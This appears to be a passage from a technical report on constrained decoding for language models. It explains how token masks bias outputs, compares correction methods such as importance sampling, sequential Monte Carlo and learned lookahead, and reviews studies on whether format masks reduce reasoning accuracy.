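In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove that the number of samples needed is roughly *e* to the power of KL(g‖q), with the divergence in natural logarithms. For one soup sentence KL(g‖q) is 0.45, so a handful of drafts is enough. If a text contains many such choices, the number grows exponentially with length. A recipe with ten independent sentences like the one about soup has a divergence of 4.5 and needs about 90 drafts, while a recipe with 20 needs about 7,800.

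Rejection sampling would need 5,900 attempts on average for one ten-sentence recipe and 34 million for one with 20 sentences. The importance-sampling threshold is never higher than the average number of attempts under rejection, because KL(g‖q) is at most log(1/Z). But rejection produces an exact sample from *g*, while importance sampling gives a weighted batch that approximates *g*.

The threshold is also approximate. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) notes that the theorem is more precise than its usual one-line summary, because its error bounds depend on how widely the logarithms of the weights are spread. For the ten-sentence recipe, this spread is large enough that the true requirement could plausibly be ten times higher or lower than 90.

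The bias from a mask can also be easy to correct even when the rule is hard to satisfy. Chatterjee and Diaconis describe a random path across a square grid that moves up or right with equal probability and must end in the opposite corner. Once the path reaches the top or right edge, only one direction is left, as if a mask had removed the other. On a grid 100 squares wide, an unconstrained walk of 200 steps reaches the corner about once in 18 attempts. By their formula, importance sampling needs only about four or five paths, because most paths reach an edge late and so have similar weights.

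### When a few texts carry the weight

A common summary of how uneven the weights are is the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size equals the number of drafts when all the weights are the same and approaches one when a single draft holds nearly all the weight. For the batch with three saucepans and two bowls, it is 2.1² / 1.65 = 2.7, so the five drafts are worth fewer than three drawn directly from *g*. For ten-sentence recipes, it takes about 525 masked drafts to match one direct draw, so 1,000 would be worth about two. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that accuracy is guaranteed once the number of drafts is far above the number needed to match one direct draw, here 525. Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that requirements based on the variance of the weights, like this one, are often much stricter than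 necessary.

The formula is a rule of thumb. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) notes that the formula ignores which quantity the user wants to estimate, and that this can introduce a substantial error. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, conclude that the formula is hard to defend even as a reasonable estimate because its derivation involves so many approximations.

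The table shows one way the effective sample size can mislead. If all five drafts boil the soup in a saucepan, every weight is 0.1 and the effective sample size is 5, the maximum, yet the saucepan's estimated share is 100% instead of 14%. Under a more extreme rule, this kind of failure is the usual outcome. Suppose the model opens by boiling the soup 99% of the time and then writes "pot" 99.9% of the time, while the rare opening about the microwave never leads to "pot". Under *g*, 91% of texts use the microwave, but six in ten batches of 50 masked drafts contain no text that does. In those batches, every weight is 0.001, the effective sample size is 50, and the estimate of *Z* is 0.001 when the true value is 0.011.

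The weights do not vary here, so their spread does not reveal the problem either. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this kind of check is unreliable in general, because with high probability it is passed by a sample size that does not depend on the problem. They suggest drawing many batches and averaging the share of the total weight that the heaviest text holds in each. If the average is below a threshold such as 0.01, the batch size is probably large enough. For the rule above, this check would show that the batches are too small, since four in ten contain a microwave sentence, and a single such sentence would hold about 95% of its batch's weight. The check fails if the important text is so rare under the mask that none of the batches includes it, and Chatterjee and Diaconis construct such a case.

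### One answer, quickly

A chat product has to show the user one reply quickly. If the program generates only one masked draft, importance sampling changes nothing, because the draft's weight is also the total weight. Dividing one by the other gives the draft a share of 100% whatever its weight was, so the user still reads about boiling soup 60% of the time.

The program could accept a masked draft with probability equal to its weight and otherwise start again. The output would then follow *g* exactly. But the average weight is *Z*, so the program would need 1/*Z* attempts on average, the same as with no mask.

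A correction therefore needs several drafts. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024) stresses that importance sampling produces a weighted set, from which a single text must then be drawn in proportion to the weights. The chance that this draw returns the saucepan is the average share in the bottom row of the table. With five drafts, the user reads about the saucepan 22% of the time, so most of the bias is gone. For the 17-string grammar, five drafts reduce the frequency of 00000 from 50% to 10%, compared with 6% under *g*. The ten-sentence recipe needs about 90 drafts, so five would be far too few.

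McCurdy and colleagues instead always return the heaviest draft, in a tool for language learners that aims for replies using a particular piece of grammar. In the soup example, this policy would return the bowl 92% of the time with five drafts and nearly always with more. Because *g* gives the bowl a probability of 86%, adding drafts moves the output further from *g*.

When the model usually obeys the rule without masking, it may be better to try rejection a few times and fall back on a masked draft. There is a 20% chance that three unmasked attempts at the soup sentence all fail. With the masked fallback, the user reads about the saucepan 23% of the time overall, nearly the same as with five weighted drafts, and the program writes only 2.1 drafts on average. At a *Z* of 0.01, the user would get the masked reply 97% of the time, after waiting for three failed attempts.

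Either correction also delays the first word. A plain masked reply can appear on the screen as the model writes it, but a program that may discard a draft has to finish it before showing anything. Writing drafts in parallel shortens the wait up to a point, but uses more computing. McCurdy and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B slowed to 60 words a minute with 32 parallel drafts, below the 70 to 90 at which they estimate second-language learners read. Pruned rejection works best when a developer wants many texts from the same prompt. In a test by Özgü and colleagues, it took 3.4 to 4.2 times longer to return its first valid text than a learned correction that runs at nearly the speed of masking.

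Some of this computing goes into drafts that the program could have recognized as poor much earlier. Lipkin and colleagues describe a rule that no word may exceed five letters, under which a model writes "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". The draft goes wrong only at the last word, where the model has no likely way to continue and the allowed mass falls sharply. An importance sampler records the low value but discounts the draft only after finishing it. Loula and colleagues point out that sequential Monte Carlo can use the same value immediately to drop the draft and move the computing to a more promising one.

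## Sequential Monte Carlo and learned lookahead

Sequential Monte Carlo and learned lookahead both aim at *g*. Sequential Monte Carlo compares several drafts, called particles, while the model is still writing them. It drops those where the mask has removed the most probability and replaces them with copies of others. Learned lookahead tries to act even earlier by estimating how likely each next token is to lead to a permitted text.

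### How the particles move

Loula and colleagues' version starts with *N* empty texts, each with a weight of 1, and repeats three steps until every text has ended.

1. Extend: for each unfinished particle, the program draws one more token from the masked probabilities.
2. Reweight: it multiplies the particle's weight by the allowed mass at that step. If there is a costlier check, such as running the code written so far, it also multiplies by the check's score after the new token divided by its score before.
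3. Resample: it draws *N* particles from the current set, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. A heavy particle may leave several copies and a light one none. Every particle then receives the average weight.

Without the third step, this is importance sampling. Resampling adds some randomness, so the program resamples only once the weights have become uneven, for example when the effective sample size falls below a third of *N*.

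In the soup example, the rule forbids "pot". Suppose three of five particles begin "Boil it in a" and two begin "Microwave it in a". At the last word, the mask removes 90% of the probability after the first opening and 10% after the second, so each boiling particle gets a weight of 0.1 and each microwave particle gets 0.9. The two microwave particles have 1.8 of the total weight of 2.1. If the program resamples, each of the five new particles has an 86% chance of being a copy of one of them. On average, 4.3 of the new particles are about microwaving and 0.7 are about boiling.

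The program does not move the particles before the last word, because all five weights stay equal until then. If 300 harmless words about boiling came between the opening and "pot", the model would write all of them in three of the five particles before any weight changed. In the grammar with 17 permitted strings, the weights change sooner, because the allowed mass falls to one half at the second digit of any string that starts with 0.

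Resampling also cannot restore an opening that no particle has. There is an 8% chance that all five particles start with boiling the soup. Their weights then all fall to 0.1, and resampling only copies the same opening.

When the text ends right after the resampling, the method has no advantage over importance sampling. With five particles, the user reads about the saucepan 22% of the time with either method. The method does better when more text follows, as in the recipe with ten independent sentences like the one about soup.

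| Method, for a ten-sentence recipe | Average number of sentences with the saucepan |
|---|---|
| Plain masking | 6.0 |
| Importance sampling, ten finished drafts | nearly 4 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, ten particles, resampled after each sentence | 1.7 |
| The target, *g* | 1.4 |

Importance sampling chooses among ten complete recipes, and all ten probably contain several saucepans. Sequential Monte Carlo chooses after every sentence, so each new sentence continues from a beginning that has already passed a selection. This repeated selection reduces variety. By the end, most of the ten recipes usually share a first sentence copied from a single particle.

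### Tests on four tasks

Loula and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. In three, they combined a mask for syntax with a check that would be too slow to run on every possible next token. In the fourth, a Python task, they used only the check.

| Task | Model | Rule in the mask | Costlier check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a described goal into a formal planning language | Llama 3.1 8B | Syntax of the planning language | Simulate the plan and compare the result with the goal written so far |
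| Propose a drug-like molecule | Llama 3.1 8B | Syntax of a chemical notation | Test whether the partial molecule is valid |
| Write Python code for data science | Llama 3 70B | None, since the model's syntax was already reliable | Run the complete statements on a test case and look for errors |
| Translate a question into SQL | Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct | SQL syntax | Test whether each column belongs to the tables in the query |

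They compared seven methods, using ten particles. The scores below are averages weighted by particle weight. They measure accuracy, except for molecules, where the score is a standard index of drug-likeness from zero to one.

| Method | Goals | Molecules | Data science | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked model | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Mask | 0.09 | 0.19 | – | 0.56 |
| Mask and weights | 0.08 | 0.23 | – | 0.60 |
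| Mask, weights and resampling | 0.40 | 0.21 | – | 0.60 |
| Mask and check | 0.29 | 0.39 | – | 0.58 |
| Mask, weights and check | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Mask, weights, check and resampling | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.62 |

Comparing the second and third rows shows the effect of correcting for masking. Both use the same kind of masked text, but the third weights each text by the product of its allowed masses. This weighting raised the score by about 0.04 on molecules and SQL and made no difference on goals. When the more computationally demanding check was also used, the weights helped only on SQL. Loula and colleagues conclude that the bias from masking may be milder on these tasks than in ordinary prose.

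In the goals column, weighting ten finished drafts left the score at 0.08, while resampling with the same weights raised it to 0.40. Both methods target the same *g*, so ten drafts were probably too few to correct a large bias. A small gain from reweighting therefore does not show that the original bias was small. On molecules, however, resampling did not improve the score until the program also used the validity check.

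Much of the remaining improvement comes from the check. With the check added, *g* also excludes texts that have correct syntax but fail the check, which changes the target rather than correcting for masking.

Loula and colleagues also tested whether methods whose output is closer to *g* give better results. They took one representative problem from each task, did 100 runs of each method that used the check, and estimated log *Z* − KL(output‖*g*). Since *Z* is the same for every method on a given problem, a higher value means output closer to *g*. Without the weights, the output was significantly further from *g* on all four problems. Resampling brought it closer on the goals and data science problems and made no significant difference on the other two. The weights improved both closeness and accuracy the most on SQL.

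The match between closeness and score is imperfect, since resampling raised the score on molecules from 0.40 to 0.58 with no significant change in closeness. The comparison also uses only one problem per task. Loula and colleagues found stronger support across all the problems by adding up the weights of equivalent answers and correlating the totals with the scores. For the full method, the correlation was 0.79 on goals, 0.83 on molecules, 0.37 on data science and 0.81 on SQL. With the mask and weights alone, it was 0.14, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.81. An answer's weight is therefore often a useful sign of its quality, though a weak one for data science.

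Resampling also reduced the computation needed. On three of the tasks, the full method matched or beat importance sampling with the same check while using a tenth as many particles. The checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token. For Python, the method resampled after each line instead of each token, because two partial programs with the same number of tokens may have reached quite different points.

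Sequential Monte Carlo does not need a mask. In McCurdy and colleagues' tool for language learners, the unmasked model writes every particle. To get a sentence with "enjoy" followed by a verb in "-ing", the tool uses a quick check to favor partial texts that already contain "enjoy", and a grammatical parser to examine the finished sentence. With checks like these, a model with half a billion parameters produced the intended grammar 98% of the time, up from 58%. This is evidence that the tool satisfies its constraints, but not that its output is close to *g*, because it always returns the highest-weight particle.

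### The ideal lookahead

The allowed mass gives a late warning because it concerns only the next token. An earlier warning would come from *h*, the probability that the unmasked model's finished text will follow the rule, given the text so far. This is 0.1 after the opening about boiling and 0.9 after the one about microwaving. Multiplying the model's probabilities for the openings by these values and rescaling gives 14% and 86%, the proportions under *g*. Making this adjustment at every token would sample from *g* exactly, using one text and no weights. At the start of a text, *h* equals *Z*. At every prefix, *h* is the average of its values after each possible next token, weighted by the model's probabilities.

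Computing *h* exactly is impractical for a language model, so every usable method estimates it. The program can use the estimate when drawing tokens or when choosing which particles to keep. In the second case, the three boiling particles would lose weight immediately after their opening.

A rough estimate still helps a great deal. Suppose the program estimates that the two openings lead to a permitted text 20% and 80% of the time, when the true figures are 10% and 90%. If it adjusts its token probabilities using these estimates, it writes about the saucepan 27% of the time, compared with 60% under the mask and 14% under *g*. It can then weight each text by its probability under the unmasked model divided by its probability under the adjusted one, which gives 0.22 for the saucepan and 0.495 for the bowl. The larger weight is 2.25 times the smaller, down from nine times under the mask. For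 the ten-sentence recipe, about 2.3 of these weighted drafts are as useful as one direct draw from *g*, while it would take 525 masked drafts to do the same.

The weights cancel any error in the estimate, so a poor estimate wastes particles but does not change the target distribution. Without weights, the error stays in the output.

### Learning the lookahead from examples

In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to make this estimate for language models. They call the estimates twist functions, a term from earlier work on sequential Monte Carlo. Training raises a network's value on the beginnings of texts that fit the target and lowers it on beginnings that the network currently rates highly. When fitting texts are too rare to collect, the method approximates them by sampling with the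 partly trained network and reweighting the results.

In one test, a small model trained on children's stories had to produce stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Drawing stories from the original model and weighting them at the end generally produced none that qualified. Resampling with the learned twists eventually came close to the target distribution. When the twists also influenced token choice, the same accuracy took orders of magnitude fewer particles, and resampling no longer made a difference.

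Zhao and colleagues then measured single texts drawn using the twists, without reweighting. For these tests, they replaced the strict rule with a graded one, so the target *g* favors a text in proportion to how well it fits.

| Task | KL(g‖q) with the new training method | KL(g‖q) with FUDGE, an earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | 1.07 | 2.00 |
| One-star product reviews | 0.47 | 0.77 |
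| Fifteen tokens that lead into ten given tokens | 8.87 | 19.85 |

Here *q* stands for the distribution that the twists produce. The lookahead was fairly accurate for a general quality such as a negative tone, and much less so when the text had to lead into particular words. On that task, a method that trains a model to write the target texts directly reached 4.90. The language models were small and are now old, so the figures are a better guide to the relative difficulty of the tasks than to what a current model would achieve. The main drawback of learned twists is that each new problem requires training its own, which is why Loula and colleagues avoided them.

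### Borrowing the lookahead from a simpler model

For some simple models of text, a program can calculate *h* exactly. Dang and colleagues use a hidden Markov model, which moves between a fixed number of hidden states and produces one token at each step. If the rule is a finite automaton, meaning a set of states with permitted moves between them, the program can combine the two into one model and use standard calculations to find the probability that a partial text will reach a valid ending within the remaining space.

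The hidden Markov model only approximates the language model, so the *h* it gives is an estimate of the language model's own. Dang and colleagues trained theirs on two million texts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Generating the texts took about two hours on an Nvidia H100, and training took 0.2 to 3 hours, depending on the number of hidden states. When generating text, the program draws each token from a blend of the language model's probabilities and the combined model's, then corrects for the blend with weights and resampling.

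On function calls in JSON, sequential Monte Carlo with an ordinary mask reached 68.2% accuracy with two particles and 69.7% with 16. With the largest hidden Markov model, it reached 69.2% with two particles and 71.5% with eight. With 16 particles, a model with one-sixteenth as many hidden states reached 71.5%, compared with 71.6% for the largest. Part of the gain over the ordinary mask is unrelated to probabilities, because some calls generated with that mask reached the length limit before they were valid.

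The SQL test separates the two effects, because it also includes the mask that respects the length limit without estimating *h*.

| Particles | Ordinary mask | Mask that respects the limit | Hidden Markov lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 56.2% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 66.8% | 67.9% |
| 8 | 67.2% | 69.0% | 69.1% |

With eight particles, nearly all the improvement comes from respecting the limit. The lookahead makes accuracy worse with one particle, because there is nothing to resample and so its errors stay in the text. These figures measure accuracy rather than divergence, so they are only indirect evidence of closeness to *g*.

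The lookahead also slows generation. Llama took 1.69 milliseconds per token without a mask and 1.83 with an ordinary one. With the smallest hidden Markov model it took 5.26 milliseconds, and with the largest 17.30, about ten times as long as with no mask. Using the extra time to run more masked particles instead would probably not close the gap on the JSON task, because going from two particles to 16 added only 1.5 points.

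### Reading the parser's state

Grammar engines already track a text's position in the grammar, and Özgü and colleagues use this record to estimate *h*. Their correction takes three inputs: the parser state, which tracks complete symbols; the lexer state, which tracks progress within a symbol; and the candidate next token.

The lexer matters because tokens often split symbols. In one grammar for logical formulas, the model might write an opening parenthesis and then "bv", the beginning of an operator. The parser cannot advance until the operator is complete, but the lexer has already narrowed the choice to "bvand", "bvlshr" and "bvor". The candidate token then indicates which of the three the model is about to write.

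To train the correction, Özgü and colleagues drew 1,000 texts per grammar from the unmasked model and labeled each token by whether its finished text was valid. They then trained a small statistical model to predict this label from the three inputs, which took at most five minutes. During generation, the program adds the logarithm of the prediction to the logit of each allowed token. It generates a single text, without resampling.

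They tried logistic regression, which adds up a score for each input, and a small neural network. The table gives averages over the same 14 bit-vector grammars they used to measure plain masking.

| Method | KL(g‖q) | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| Correction by neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| Correction by logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| Logistic regression on the next token alone | 0.129 | 2.45 |
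| ASAp, limited to 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |

The two full corrections removed more than three-quarters of the measured divergence. Logistic regression was faster than plain masking, probably because it avoided choices that force the model into long endings. Comparing the third and fourth rows shows that most of the benefit comes from the parser and the lexer. As before, the measurement covers only valid texts that the unmasked model produced in 1,000 attempts.

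The results for SQL were less consistent. The corrections improved on masking for most of the four queries, but masking remained closest to *g* on the only query that joined two tables. On that query, the outcome depends on which table a column belongs to, so two prefixes can have the same parser state but very different chances of success. The correction still has to give them similar estimates.

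A word ban would probably be harder still. A parser that only checks for "pot" is in the same state after "Boil it in a" as after "Microwave it in a". The correction could learn to prefer "Microwave" as a first token, but once both texts had reached "in a", its inputs would no longer distinguish them. The advantage of a learned twist function is that a language model reading the whole sentence could still tell them apart.

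### Adaptive rejection and Markov chains

Other methods approach *g* by revising their samples, which takes extra computation on every request. ASAp, the last row of the table, records beginnings that lead to dead ends and adjusts later samples accordingly. With the limit of 100 samples, it was still further from *g* than plain masking, and on the full SQL grammar it needed about 84 minutes to write one text. Markov chain methods start from one permitted text and repeatedly propose changes, accepting or rejecting each so that the results gradually approach *g*. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues used this kind of method for their ten rounds of correction on bit-vector problems. In a small timing comparison by Özgü and colleagues, a Markov chain method took 2.4 to 20 times as long per valid text as the parser-state correction. Constrained adaptive rejection, the pruned sampler that follows *g*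 exactly, rejected 44–62% of its attempts. Training a correction in advance is therefore attractive when many requests share a grammar, while exact rejection needs no training and leaves no error.

### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models start with a row of blank positions and fill them over several steps, in an order that can vary rather than from left to right. At each step, the model predicts every blank independently of the others, and the program keeps only some of the predictions.

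Masking each position separately does not work for diffusion language models. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a full stop is allowed in either position, but independent choices can produce "..". The paper's method samples all the blanks together from the model's current predictions, restricted exactly to combinations that satisfy the rule. On a test of function calls, it raised the accuracy of the open model Dream-7B from 22.3% to 69.0% under random sampling and added less than 5% to the running time.

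*Twist, Don't Tilt* (Thimmaiah, Marinov and colleagues, 2026) proves that a method that is exact at each step is still biased over the whole sequence of steps. Its example has three positions, and the last already holds *b*. The rule allows any number of *a*'s followed by at least one *b*. The model fills the second position first and initially gives *a* and *b* equal probability at each empty position.

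If the second position becomes *a*, the first must also be *a*, which the model currently gives a probability of 0.5. If the second becomes *b*, the first can be either letter. The step-by-step method therefore chooses *a* for the second position with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one-third. But once that *a* is in place, the model's probability of *a* in the first position rises to 0.9, so the correct probability of choosing *a* for the second position was 0.9 / (0.9 + 1), or 9/19, about 47%.

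A left-to-right mask ignores the chance of a valid ending. The diffusion method accounts for that chance, but calculates it from predictions that the model will change as soon as it sees the new token. The two calculations agree if the program fills every blank in one step, or if the rule forbids nothing.

Thimmaiah and colleagues correct the bias with sequential Monte Carlo. After each step, they multiply each particle's weight by the new probability of a valid ending divided by the old one, which in the example is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. The step-by-step method already computes both probabilities. On 94 JSON tasks with the base version of Dream-7B, the average time rose from 22 seconds to 42 with four particles. With or without the correction, 98% of outputs fitted the schema, so checking validity alone would not reveal the bias.

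### The samplers compared

The table compares the methods for ordinary left-to-right models.

| Method | Distribution sampled | Does the output obey the rule? | Cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain masking | *q* | Yes, if the text reaches a valid ending before the length limit | About 8% more time than no mask in one test | Overproduces texts along which the mask removed the most probability |
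| Rejection sampling | *g*, exactly | Yes, once a draft passes | 1/*Z* complete drafts on average | Takes too long when the model rarely obeys the rule |
| Importance sampling | Approaches *g* as the number of drafts grows | Yes, if at least one masked draft reaches a valid ending | Several complete drafts, with the number growing exponentially in KL(g‖q) | A few drafts carry nearly all the weight, or the important ones never appear |
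| Sequential Monte Carlo | Approaches *g* as the number of particles grows | Yes, if at least one masked particle reaches a valid ending and passes any checks | Several particles at once, plus any checks | Cannot react before the weights change, and copying reduces variety |
| Learned lookahead | *g* if the estimate is exact; otherwise an approximation that weights can correct | Yes, if a mask still applies and the text reaches a valid ending | Training, then from slightly less time than masking (parser state) to about ten times that of an unmasked model (hidden Markov model) | Errors in the estimate stay in the output unless the program also uses weights |

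## Whether masking makes reasoning worse

A mask can change whether an answer is right as well as how it is worded. In 2024, Tam and colleagues compared free-form answers with answers in JSON, XML and YAML. According to Fan's *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), they found that format restrictions significantly lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, and that stricter restrictions lowered it more. Much of the research that followed tried to correct the bias from masking. But developers who use a format mask usually also describe the format in the prompt, so the lower accuracy could come from the instructions, the mask or both.

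### Separating the prompt from the mask

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the two effects separately. It tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four closed models, available only through a company's API. The reasoning tasks were competition mathematics (MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX.

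The comparison has three steps:

1. The model answers freely, and the prompt does not mention a format.
2. The prompt describes the format and gives examples, but there is no mask.
3. The prompt stays the same, and a mask enforces the format.

On the open-weight models, the format prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and the mask by 1.6. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect. In 36 of those, the effect already appeared with the prompt alone, while only three showed a loss from the mask alone.

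Lee and colleagues counted correct answers even if they broke the format, so these losses are not just formatting errors. Across all versions of the format prompt, the mask raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Free-form answers were correct 61.5% of the time.

Some effects are larger than the averages. For mathematics in JSON, the published figures for the six open models work out to a loss of 6.6 points from the prompt and another 4.3 from the mask. The smallest model, SmolLM3-3B, lost 11.9 points without the mask and 22.8 with it.

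Most of the harm seems to come from making the model reason and format its answer at the same time. In 71% of comparisons, the structured answer was shorter than the free-form one. Correct answers were most likely to become wrong when the format made the text much shorter or much longer, and this pattern was nearly the same with and without the mask. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second pass significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations and reduced it in two. Extended thinking, in which the model reasons in a hidden scratchpad before replying, removed nearly all of the loss on reasoning tasks.

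Three of the closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, did no worse on average with the format prompt. Haiku and Grok, for which only a JSON mask was available, scored slightly above their free-form baselines when it was applied. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points with the prompt alone and 8.0 with the mask.

GPT-5.4 nano handled JSON masks well but did much worse with other grammars. On mathematics, its accuracy fell by 59.4 points with an XML mask and by 28.7 with a LaTeX mask, but by less than three points when the prompt asked for those formats without a mask. With the masks, its answers shortened from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, and it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". With the same XML prompt and mask, GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% and GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5%. Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's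 training in structured output concentrated on JSON.

They did not test a mask without format instructions, because that combination produced incoherent text. This omission matters for guardrails because an operator can ban words without telling the model. The 1.6-point loss applies to a mask that enforces instructions already in the prompt, and it may not predict the effect of an unannounced ban well.

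### When a mask cannot hurt

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that if the prompt and reasoning are fixed, masking only the final answer cannot lower the probability of a correct answer that the rule permits. If a permitted answer *y* has probability p(y) without the mask, its probability with the mask is q(y) = p(y) / C(y), where C(y) is the product of the allowed masses. C(y) is never more than one, so q(y) is at least p(y), and it is greater if the mask removes any probability while *y* is being generated.

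The mask cannot hurt a permitted answer under greedy decoding either, because it then changes only answers that broke the rule.

The proof compares the masked model with *p*, which is an easier standard to meet than *g*. In the soup example, suppose microwaving the soup in a bowl is the correct answer. The mask raises its probability from 0.36 to 0.40, as the proof requires, but it also raises the probability of the wrong answer from 0.06 to 0.60. Discarding and retrying would give the correct answer with probability 0.86.

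The rule also has to permit the correct answer in the form the model would use. Nguyen and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 9B to solve grade-school word problems from GSM8K, a standard test, and reply in JSON. Its accuracy was 0% without a mask and 86.7% with one, but only 0.2% of its unmasked replies were readable by the scoring program. Across models, common faults were putting an explanation before the JSON and wrapping the JSON in a Markdown code block. A more tolerant program could have recovered many of these answers. Lee and colleagues gave credit for correct answers in the wrong format, which helps explain why they found a small loss from masking where Nguyen and colleagues found gains.

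The proof does not cover a mask that acts while the model is still reasoning. Suppose a model writes "Wait" in half of its solutions, usually before checking its work, and gets 80% of those right and 60% of the others, for an overall accuracy of 70%. If a ban on "Wait" makes the model skip the check, its accuracy may fall to 60%. Correct solutions without "Wait" then rise from 30% of all outputs to 60%, but the ban removes the correct solutions with "Wait", which made up 40%. If the model writes "Let me check" instead and still checks its work, accuracy stays at 70%. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the effect is indeterminate when a rule removes some good reasoning and leaves some bad reasoning.

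### Gains from different kinds of rule

Nguyen and colleagues tested ten open models on GSM8K, competition mathematics and a letter puzzle. They distinguish format rules, which fix the layout of an answer, validity rules, which exclude impossible answers, and reasoning rules, which control how the model works towards an answer.

In the letter puzzle, the model had to join the last letters of four names, and the validity rule required an answer of exactly four letters. The table gives accuracy when the model reasoned freely and the mask applied only to the final answer.

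| Model | No mask | Format rule | Format and validity rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.5% | 42.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 50.1% | 63.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

For most models, the format rule changed little because they already followed the format. The validity rule changed much more, because the length of an answer is a clue to what it is. In one reply, the model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then answered "oya". The mask prevented it from stopping after three letters, so it wrote "oyaa". The model had already finished reasoning, so the improvement came from copying the result correctly.

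The reasoning rule made the model begin with "Let's think step by step". This generally improved accuracy on GSM8K and on problems from the 2026 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, but Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on the AIME fell by 6.6 points.

A test on film reviews is closer to a word ban. The prompt asked the model to label each review "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask allowed only ten substitutes, such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points across four models, and the best model dropped from 94.6% to 85.8%. The models usually chose a substitute with the right meaning, but banning the normal wording still caused errors on a task that needs little reasoning. The proof does not apply here because the mask removed the answer that the prompt defined as correct.

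### Drafting first and masking afterwards

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* reaches the opposite conclusion to Lee and colleagues about where the loss comes from. It tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on MATH-500, using a JSON schema with a list of reasoning steps followed by an answer.

| Model size (parameters) | Plain prompt | Prompt describes the JSON | Same prompt with a mask |
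|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% |
| 3 billion | 54.2% | 50.3% | 33.4% |
| 7 billion | 71.4% | 71.2% | 43.6% |
| 8 billion | 39.2% | 38.0% | 28.6% |
| 14 billion | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.6% |

The prompt lowered scores by 0.2 to 5.2 points, and the mask lowered them by a further 9.4 to 27.6. The schema had a field for reasoning, so a lack of room for reasoning cannot explain the loss.

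The scoring explains part of the disagreement. This table counts any correct answer, while the paper's main results also require valid JSON. By that stricter standard, prompting for JSON without a mask scored 6.4% on the smallest model and 47.0% on the largest, almost the same as the masked scores of 6.0% and 47.6%. The four models in between show a similar pattern. The unmasked models also gave many correct answers that were not valid JSON, and the mask turned few of these into correct JSON. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' proof, which establishes only that masking does not make correct answers in the right format rarer.

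Lee and colleagues found a much smaller loss from masking on the same benchmark. They also gave credit for correct answers in the wrong format, so the scoring does not explain the difference, but they used different models and a different method of checking answers. They found that an automatic answer extractor exaggerated the average loss from formatting on MATH-500, putting it at 10.1 points, compared with 6.6 when a language model judged the answers. The size of the mask's effect on small models is therefore uncertain.

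The paper's remedy is draft-conditioned constrained decoding. The model first writes a free-form draft. The program then adds the draft to the prompt, and the model writes the structured answer with the mask on. Because the solution is already in the prompt, the model gives more probability to tokens that fit the format. For the 1-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the average allowed mass rose from 0.46 to 0.82.

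| Model size (parameters) | GSM8K, mask only | GSM8K, draft then mask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 15.2% | 39.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 49.4% | 73.9% |
| 3 billion | 73.2% | 84.5% |
| 14 billion | 86.4% | 95.2% |

The extra text explains only part of the improvement. When both methods had a total of 900 tokens, drafting first still raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 6.4% to 15.8% for the smallest model and from 28.6% to 32.2% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

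The second step can still introduce errors. Across four models, it kept a correct draft's answer 73% to 84% of the time and corrected a wrong draft at most 3.3% of the time. Ordinary copying mistakes, rather than the mask, may explain some of the lost answers.

Letting a model reason before the mask starts does not always prevent a loss in accuracy. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, scored 63.2% on MATH-500 without a required structure. It scored 51.2% when the mask applied only to the answer, after the model had finished thinking. When the model wrote a full draft that was then passed to a second small model, the score rose back to 62.6%. Lee and colleagues found that thinking first removed most of the loss, but in their tests most of the loss had come from the prompt.

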